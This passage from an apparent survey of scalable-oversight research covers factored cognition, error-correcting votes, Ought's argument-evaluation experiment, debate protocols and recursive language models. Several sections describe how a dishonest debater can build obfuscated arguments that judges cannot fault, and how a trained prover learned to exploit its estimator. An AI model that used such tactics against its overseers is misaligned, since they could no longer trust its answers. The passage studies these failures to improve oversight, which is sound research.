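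Yudkowsky also objected that it is easier to check that something does a job than that it does nothing else. Anyone can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send hidden phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have only that person's aims, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of this would already have to be dangerously powerful. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. He wanted a smarter, amplified overseer to inspect the weaker agent's reasoning for hidden purposes, and other techniques to find situations where that agent might fail. He called both problems hard and said he would largely give up hope if someone showed that either was impossible.

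### Wentworth and the limits of division

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that people already know a great deal about which problems can be divided. Production lines divide manufacturing well, and competitive markets do the same for goods that many firms can supply interchangeably. But people don't know how to divide problems in general. A plan that relies on division for AI safety has to divide its subproblems too, and then their subproblems. Wentworth argued that a single subproblem that people can't divide may ruin the result. If each of 500 subproblems had an independent 99 per cent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them were would be less than one per cent.

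That calculation is too pessimistic if one person in the tree can solve an awkward subproblem whole, as happens when an organisation hires a specialist. In a low-bandwidth scheme, though, that person would have to read a long input, with the risk of attack that the scheme is supposed to prevent. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger against meta-execution than against delegation among people who may read inputs of any length.

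Commenters also disputed his reading of human experience. One took him to claim that adding people to a project brings no benefit, and answered that each extra person usually adds less than the last but still adds something. Companies regularly achieve what no individual could, often by having different departments work on different parts of one product. This answers the claim about extra people but supports meta-execution less, because its executors lack the shared knowledge that a company's employees have of what they are making.

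Wentworth also replied to the argument that copies of one cooperative agent would avoid the rivalries of human institutions. He argued that the pressures that distort institutions act regardless of what their members intend, and that imitations of people would bring those pressures with them. Most proposals for dividing problems, including HCH, build the group from such imitations. An imitation of a helpful person with no career to protect might behave better than an office worker, but a shared goal would not be enough to stop patterns that spread simply because people tend to repeat them.

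The two sides disagree less about the general principle than it seems. Wentworth wrote that combining interpretable parts doesn't necessarily give an interpretable system, and a critic answered that no supporter of factored cognition would disagree. Supporters believe that people can choose to combine parts in ways that keep the system interpretable, as they have in many very complicated systems that somebody can still understand. Both called doing this the central problem. Wentworth considers it an open research question, while his critic expects it to be mostly engineering.

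### Whether a narrow overseer could compete

A safe AI system is competitive if it works about as well as an unsafe one at a similar cost. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach, because other developers would build faster systems without the safeguards. According to Saunders, Christiano's approach is meant only to match some known machine learning method that lacks its safety properties. By that standard, a system that translates worse than an ordinary neural network has failed, unless it can recover the skill from outside sources quickly and cheaply enough.

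Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on related training schemes, told Dai in a later discussion that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked. Dai asked whether Christiano agreed. As far as Dai knew, Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them. Hubinger would let overseers read more and handle strange inputs another way, perhaps by filtering what reaches the people in HCH. He also expected the human overseer to leave the process early, once the model had learned to divide questions by itself. The filter would then have to detect a harmful input without being corrupted by it, which is the problem the low-bandwidth overseer was meant to solve.

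## Combining many separate answers into one verdict

Even if people can divide a task without losing the knowledge it requires, a delegation tree has to combine many answers into one, and some of those answers will be wrong. In the eight-number example, a single comparer who picked 45 over 7 spoiled the result, and nobody higher up could notice. The harm from such mistakes depends on how many answers the verdict relies on and whether different executors make the same mistakes.

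### How errors add up

Suppose an executor gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the verdict is right only if all 200 steps are right. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

Some trees are much less fragile. When executors look for the smallest number in a list by comparing pairs, only the comparisons involving that number have to be right. In a list of about a million numbers, that is just 20 of the more than a million comparisons, so comparers with a one per cent error rate succeed 82 per cent of the time. Adding up the same list would require all million additions to be right, and the chance of success would be practically zero.

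Voting can reduce errors. If three executors do each step independently and the majority answer stands, a step fails only when at least two are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. This triples the work, but all 200 steps then succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the executors fail independently, but copies of one model may all misread the same sentence in the same way. If they always fail together, three votes are no better than one. The middle column of this table shows a milder case, in which all copies share one in ten of their errors and make the rest independently.

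| Votes per step | Chance that all 200 steps succeed, with independent errors | With one error in ten shared | With all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% | 13% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 82% | 13% |

More votes can't raise the middle column any further, because one step in a thousand defeats every voter, just as an attack would.

### Voting when good answers differ

Majority voting also depends on correct answers matching. Two executors who compare 7 and 45 will agree if both are right, but two who suggest improvements to a plant's cooling system may give different good answers. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy of an agent picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, voting can't bring the error rate below one per cent.

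His 2016 proposal for reliability amplification therefore adds discussion. Three copies talk, and each proposes an action. Each then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that a copy has gone wrong. The probability that two of the three go wrong together is only about 3ε². The probability that just one goes wrong is about 3ε, and a random choice would pick its proposal in a third of those cases, which leaves the failure rate at about ε. The scheme therefore helps only if the good copies can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance.

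If ε is one per cent and a bad proposal wins one time in ten instead of one in three, the failure rate falls to about 0.32 per cent. A chain of 200 steps then succeeds 52 per cent of the time, which is much better than 13 per cent but well short of the 94 per cent that matching answers allow.

Amplification works against this gain. If ten copies work together and any one of them can ruin the result, a one per cent error rate becomes nearly ten per cent. A majority vote among three such groups reduces this to 2.6 per cent, which is still worse than a single copy. If each copy fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, however, the group fails one per cent of the time and the vote reduces this to 0.03 per cent. With ten copies per group and three groups per vote, repeating the cycle improves reliability only if the first agent fails less than about once in 300 tries. Christiano thought some combination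 of the two procedures would probably produce a net gain, but he wasn't sure.

He also saw problems that ordinary error correction doesn't have. If each copy has its own long plan, choosing one copy's first action commits the group to that copy, because the others don't know how to continue. The copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also tip the vote towards a proposal with a flaw too subtle for them to see. Criticising one another also leaves the copies less time for the task.

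### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far voting can go when correct answers do match one another. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading language models of the time, working alone, rarely got past five or six disks.

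MAKER makes a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the full history. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the prompt for the next call.

For each move, the system keeps making calls until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

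pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so an attempt at the whole puzzle would still fail about two times in three. A lead of four reduces this to once in 96 million moves, and the attempt would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps. For a 90 per cent chance of success at the same error rate, a task of a thousand steps needs a lead of two, a million steps need four, and a billion need five. The total cost of a task of *s* steps therefore grows roughly in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Giving each call more moves costs far more, because one mistake makes the whole sequence wrong and long sequences rarely match exactly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving a million-step task with a thousand moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much as solving it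 with one move per call.

In the actual run, the model's error rate was around one in a thousand, and the system used a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly. The first three votes settled most moves, but one move needed 18 rounds.

That move is a sign of shared errors. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about ten per cent of the time. They were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong. The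 researchers suggest that rewording prompts could reduce shared errors further, much as Christiano hoped random wording would hinder attacks.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, every step asks the same kind of question, and each has one right answer that a program can match exactly. The error rate also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and say they tested only the first. In a smaller experiment, agents also proposed ways to split a task and voted on the proposals. The early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but people already know how to divide multiplication into steps. The researchers see the main open question as whether important problems without a known method can be divided this finely.

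### Judging a film review one step at a time

Arguments in ordinary language are a harder case. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

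The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or false. The argument consisted of quotes from the review at depth 1, and of subclaims with their own supporting quotes at depth 2. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Some judges, without seeing the review, estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotes. Others, also without seeing it, estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

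Under this weakest-link rule, one visible fault is enough to stop a false claim, but a true claim is more likely to be wrongly rejected the more steps it has. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a true claim with four steps passes 66 per cent of the time, and one with 20 steps only 12 per cent.

Ought analysed 49 claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so any success had to come from the arguments.

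Judges often gave widely different estimates for the same step, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined those estimates. The researchers had to choose which percentile of the estimates to use for each step and the threshold it had to exceed. The table covers depth 2. Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

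| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The researchers chose the first row after seeing the data, because it had the highest recall of the rows with precision above 0.8. Eleven claims passed, ten of them true, and 14 true claims failed. One more false claim among those that passed would have lowered precision to 0.83. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the best setting seems to separate some true claims from false ones. However, a fresh set of reviews might well give worse results.

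The first two rows use almost the lowest estimate for each step, so one sceptical judge can reject a step. This approach probably worked better because most judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even those that supported false claims.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both were relevant, but neither showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes from the review, so they couldn't point out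 that something was missing from the argument.

In another case, the evidence against a claim was scattered. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotes called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit enough of this into a 200-character rebuttal. Eight of the nine false claims also had at least one step that was too complicated, so the division had not gone far enough.

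Twelve true claims also failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these failures. Six of the claims had indirect evidence, as when a reviewer spends a paragraph making a film sound good but never says so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases.

The experiment doesn't show whether they would. At depth 1, the best setting had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, too close to the depth-2 figures to establish a difference. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text than depth-1 judges. The same Ought employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited small trees. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although the researchers excluded judgements when participants said this had influenced them.

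### A fault that nobody can find

Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims instead of only quoting, which would bring the method closer to debate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but not what they call obfuscated arguments.

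In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. The argument is too long to check in full, and a few faults are enough to make it invalid. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists it has a fault somewhere.

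Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number *X* and claiming that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, and finding those is much harder than running the test. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range in two. Barnes and Christiano chose this example because its structure is easy to see. They don't think it would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a missing factor is so hard to find.

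The same trick works in logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can then defend each assertion with two more in a similar way. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. A debate that follows a single path at random has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

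Voting among judges doesn't solve this, because a judge who reaches one of the other 1,023 assertions and accepts it has made no mistake. Checking all 1,024 would expose the fault, but the debate was meant to avoid that work. A judge with a one per cent error rate would also wrongly reject about ten sound assertions.

Human debaters made dishonest arguments about physics that looked honest, without using formal logic. The dishonest debater chose subclaims that would probably be true if the wrong answer were correct, and that otherwise were about equally likely to be true or false. After enough rounds, the debater either was defending something true or had several false assumptions to build on. Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could make such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

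Barnes and Christiano considered this a possible limit on amplification too. A delegation tree can contain subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, yet every answer in the tree may look plausible. The controller can't tell such a tree from a sound one without expanding it. They concluded that people might be able to trust an argument only when random checks would probably expose a fault if the argument were wrong. The argument would have to be fairly small, or robust enough that it could be wrong only if it contained many faults.

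### Asking for probabilities instead of a fault

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the honest opponent has to do. One AI, the prover Alice, defends an answer. The other, the estimator Bob, no longer has to find the fault and only has to give reasonable probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim under discussion is true.
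2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
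5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that.
6. In the last round, a human judges the claim directly, and the players settle their bet on Bob's estimate.

Alice's and Bob's payoffs are zero-sum. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who eventually exposes a bad estimate gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that one of the four is false, with each equally likely. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, and it gives each subclaim a 75 per cent chance of being true. If Alice sends one to the human judge and bets that 75 per cent is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise. Her average gain is zero whichever way she bets. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to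 name the false subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, can secure a positive average payoff against any Bob, however powerful. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can limit her average payoff according to how often her answers are correct. Training Alice to maximise her payoff should then lead her to answer almost all questions correctly, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each one. Each claim also has to be split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but about a billion for ten.

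### How much an argument can depend on one step

An argument is stable if small changes in its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing. Three of the authors corrected this definition because of an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

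Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. An opponent would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, to overturn the majority. If the opponent picks that quarter at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of changing, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, discrediting any one of the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. For a proof in which all 100 steps must be right, ρ is 100.

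The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of rounds. Checking the whole tree takes work in proportion to *q*ᵈ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim, so debate saves work only when ρ is smaller than *q*. In the logical trick with ten levels, each claim has two subclaims and both must be true, so ρ and *q* are both 2. Both methods then scale with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and debate saves nothing over checking every assertion.

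Alice can't rely on winning with a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), written before the correction, explains that enough independent pieces of evidence make a stable argument possible, by a method similar to majority voting. The evidence must then be independent, just as voting needs independent executors, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether human judges could tell that three pieces of evidence really are independent.

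In the discussion of that post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she said the protocol didn't solve their original examples. It guards against deception partly by excluding honest arguments that depend on every step. Irving agreed. He also said Bob must have access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice, since a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob has no way to assess.

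Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges were consistently biased, for instance against claims that sounded negative. Irving called this a big issue. The bias could make the full tree of human judgements wrong, and then a debate that perfectly reproduced the tree's verdict would be wrong too.

### Tests and a simpler protocol

The second guarantee is that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that proves it uses the true answers, so nobody can run it to build him, and he has to come from training instead. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. They used larger language models in place of the human judge, trained the estimator to match those models' verdicts, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

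Training did not produce truthful debate. The prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the two settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, not just the size of the models. Experiments with models this small can't determine whether they are right, since the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. The result does show that training can fail to find a good strategy that exists, a possibility the theorem leaves open.

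Ordinary debate has had more encouraging results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested it on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, but only when the judge, a weaker model, was capable enough.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives Bob a protocol for challenging Alice's claim. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on too few of them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the way the subclaims combine, and the debate continues with that one. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support must not support her, so Bob has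 at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, he reaches a false claim in at least one in 64 debates on average, even if each claim has 99 subclaims and the whole tree has 970,299 branches.

This protocol covers the same stable problems as the earlier one, but its guarantee applies to every question, not just to the average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier. They prove that the number of questions put to human judges can't be reduced much further. Any protocol that learns how judges decide only by asking them questions must ask a number at least proportional to ρᵈ.

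Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that when an argument depends on every step, debaters could supply proofs that a program such as Lean checks line by line, instead of relying on human judgement. Debaters could then use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The chemical plant's safety argument would probably need proofs for calculations such as the pressure in a tank, where one wrong line can ruin the result, and debate for conclusions drawn from thousands of valve inspections, which a few bad records need not overturn.

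## Language models that call themselves on parts of a long input

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. Several systems get around this by building a delegation tree entirely out of model calls. They were designed to handle long inputs, not to protect an overseer from manipulation, but their results still show how well delegation works when models divide the task as well as answer the parts.

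### Summarising a book from its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the models had a context window of only 2,048 tokens. A program cut each book into passages by a fixed rule. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. For context, the program also showed the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

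People provided the training data by writing a summary for one point in the tree or choosing the better of two summaries. They compared each summary only with the text the model had summarised, so nobody had to read a whole book to judge a summary. If people had read whole books, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

Judging each summary this way can miss errors that are apparent only from the surrounding text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person who compared that summary with the passage might well accept it, and the higher-level summaries built from it would then repeat the mistake.

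In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it out of seven. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15 per cent scored five, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. A model trained on only the first branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The tasks at different levels are very similar, so people may need to supervise only a small part of such a tree. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage.

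### A prompt stored as a variable

A fixed rule divides every book in the same way, whatever the reader wants to know. In December 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, described a system in which the model chooses how to divide its input. It works as follows:

1. A program stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. It tells the controller how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to get at its parts.
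2. The controller writes code that can search the prompt, cut out passages or print them.
3. The program runs the code and shows the controller a shortened version of anything it prints. Full results stay in variables.
4. The code can also send a question and a piece of text to an executor, which is another model call. It can do this inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of calls.
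5. The controller writes more code until it marks a reply or a variable as the final answer.

Other coding agents can also run programs and call further models, but many start by putting the whole prompt into the controller's context window. They also have to write out each subtask themselves, which limits how many they can delegate. In a recursive language model, code writes the subtasks and can join the replies into an answer longer than any single model could produce.

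Zhang and colleagues describe these systems by their maximum depth. At depth 0, the controller has the Python session but no executors. At depth 1, it can call executors, which answer directly from the text they receive. At greater depths, executors can have Python sessions and executors of their own. Most experiments used depth 1, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the controller and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the executors.

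### Finding a festival in a thousand documents

One query came with 1,000 documents containing 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what fits in GPT-5's context window. The task was to find who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The query did not include the name of the stew or the town.

The controller began by writing a keyword search. Some keywords, such as "beauty pageant", came from the question. Others were guesses from its own knowledge, including "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a province of the Philippines. For each keyword, the code printed up to five matches with about 400 characters of text on either side. The search took less than a fifth of a second.

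One passage looked promising, so the controller sent it to an executor, which identified Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner. The controller then asked another executor to confirm the year, the anniversary and the winner from the same article. That executor returned 2017, the thirteenth year, and Maria Camille Dalmacio. A third executor removed the middle name, and the controller returned the correct answer.

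The whole run cost 7.9 cents. Having GPT-5-mini read every document would have cost about two dollars at the rate Zhang and colleagues use. The saving came from skipping almost all of the text, which worked because the controller guessed useful keywords. The confirmation used the same article as the first answer, so it could have caught a misreading but not an error in the article.

Another run failed on an input of only 32,000 tokens. The controller, the open model Qwen3-Coder, had to list pairs of users who had asked certain types of question. It sent the questions to executors for sorting, built the list in code and stored it in a variable. Instead of returning the list, it repeated the work five times, then wrote out a different answer itself, which was wrong. This run cost $1.12, about 14 times as much as the festival query.

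### What the benchmarks measured

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that need different amounts of reading:

- **CodeQA** has 50 multiple-choice questions about software projects of up to 4.2 million tokens.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** has 150 questions like the one about the festival, each with 1,000 documents.
- **OOLONG** has 50 questions about long lists of quiz questions. The model has to decide what type of answer each quiz question calls for, such as a place or a number, and then count or compare the types. It therefore has to use nearly every line.
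- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 tasks that ask for every pair of users who meet some condition, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the input.

The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question where Zhang and colleagues report it. The OOLONG-Pairs score combines the share of listed pairs that were correct with the share of all correct pairs that the system listed.

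| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 ($0.13) | 0 | 44 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarising | 58 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct, an agent with the prompt in its window, plus model calls | 24 ($0.06) | 0 | 40 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Claude Code, with the input in a file | 62 ($1.25) | 84 ($2.03) | 48 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
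| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58 ($0.18) | 88 ($0.44) | 36 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.51) | 58 ($0.51) | 76 ($0.39) |

Across the four benchmarks, the median relative gain at depth 1 was 26 per cent over repeated summarising, 130 per cent over CodeAct with model calls and 13 per cent over Claude Code. The 26 per cent figure is midway between gains of 22 per cent on OOLONG and 30 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. Claude Code used a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

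OpenCode is a closer comparison, because it used GPT-5 and kept the input in a file. The same calculation gives a median gain of only about 2 per cent over it. OpenCode did slightly better on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, slightly worse on OOLONG, and far worse on OOLONG-Pairs. Keeping the input outside the window therefore seems to account for most of the improvement when the answer is in a few places. Calling executors matters more when the system must interpret every line, because code can search for a word but cannot classify a question by the type of answer it needs. Without executors, Qwen3-Coder relied on keywords instead.

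Costs varied widely between runs. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few long runs pushed the average above it. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of calls for a task on which GPT-5 made about ten, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its instructions.

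They also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. The model alone solved 38.7 per cent, and a recursive version solved 50.6 per cent. When people added detailed advice on how to divide the problems, the recursive version solved 65.6 per cent, so the model could use a good decomposition but often failed to find one. The advice was for the controller to leave all the reasoning to executors and to check every reply before using it, for example by asking another executor the same question in different words. On the mathematics problems, the model alone solved 26 per cent, while the recursive version solved 5.6 per cent without the advice and 32 per cent with it.

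### Training a model to delegate

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to act as a controller. They ran a larger model, Qwen3-Coder, on 750 long-document tasks and removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. A program fixed common mistakes, such as marking the final answer incorrectly, which affected 16 per cent of turns. Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate what the larger model had done at each turn. Training took 48 hours of computing time on an H100, an AI chip.

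The trained model beat the untrained version by a median of 28 per cent across the four benchmarks, although the training tasks came from a different set. It was also more than three times as fast, and on three benchmarks its scores came close to those of GPT-5 working alone. The researchers trained only the controller's role, because an executor's job is much like answering an ordinary request.

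Here the model learns to run the tree, so people can still inspect the questions and replies, whereas distillation in iterated amplification trains the new model to give the whole tree's answers directly. The model here also learned from a larger one, and the experiment did not test whether a model can keep improving by imitating teams of its own copies.

### Whether more recursion helps

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran three of the benchmarks with and without executors. With GPT-5 as the controller, removing the executors raised the score on CodeQA from 59.5 to 65.2 and on BrowseComp-Plus from 86 to 89.7, but lowered it on OOLONG from 53 to 50.5. With Qwen3-Coder, removing them lowered all three scores. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason these systems work, but they left out OOLONG-Pairs,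 where executors had helped GPT-5 most.

Their own method makes eight attempts at each question and keeps those that reach the most common answer. It then selects one that was short and whose steps the model rated with high confidence. With GPT-5 and executors, this raised the OOLONG score from 53 to 65.5. Without executors, it reached 74.1 on CodeQA and 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. Under their formula, the attempts left after the vote all have the same answer, so length and confidence can affect the result only when the vote is tied. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from voting among whole attempts. Eight attempts can run in parallel without taking longer than one, but they cost roughly eight times as much.

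Deeper recursion can also do harm. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two newer open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 questions per condition. One task was to find a phrase hidden in unrelated text, and the other was OOLONG with inputs of up to 65,536 tokens.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hidden phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
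| Kimi, hidden phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the phrase on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Its token use also rose sharply at depth 1, but fell from 25,200 to 20,100 at depth 2. Wang suggests that some of the deeper runs crashed early and others got stuck in slow loops. In one run, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" in the text, but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data. In another, Kimi returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

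Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70 per cent on the hidden phrase is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance. Its fall from 100 to 70 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is misleading because the model found the answers but gave them in long explanations that the scoring program rejected. The rise to 42.1 per cent may therefore reflect better formatting more than better reading.

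Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-Coder, whose OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. They attribute the drop to frequent errors in the model's code, which spread once executors wrote code too. GPT-5 made fewer such errors, and its OOLONG-Pairs score rose with each added level up to depth 3. Extra depth seems to help when a model manages each level reliably and the task needs the extra work.

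### What recursion adds in theory

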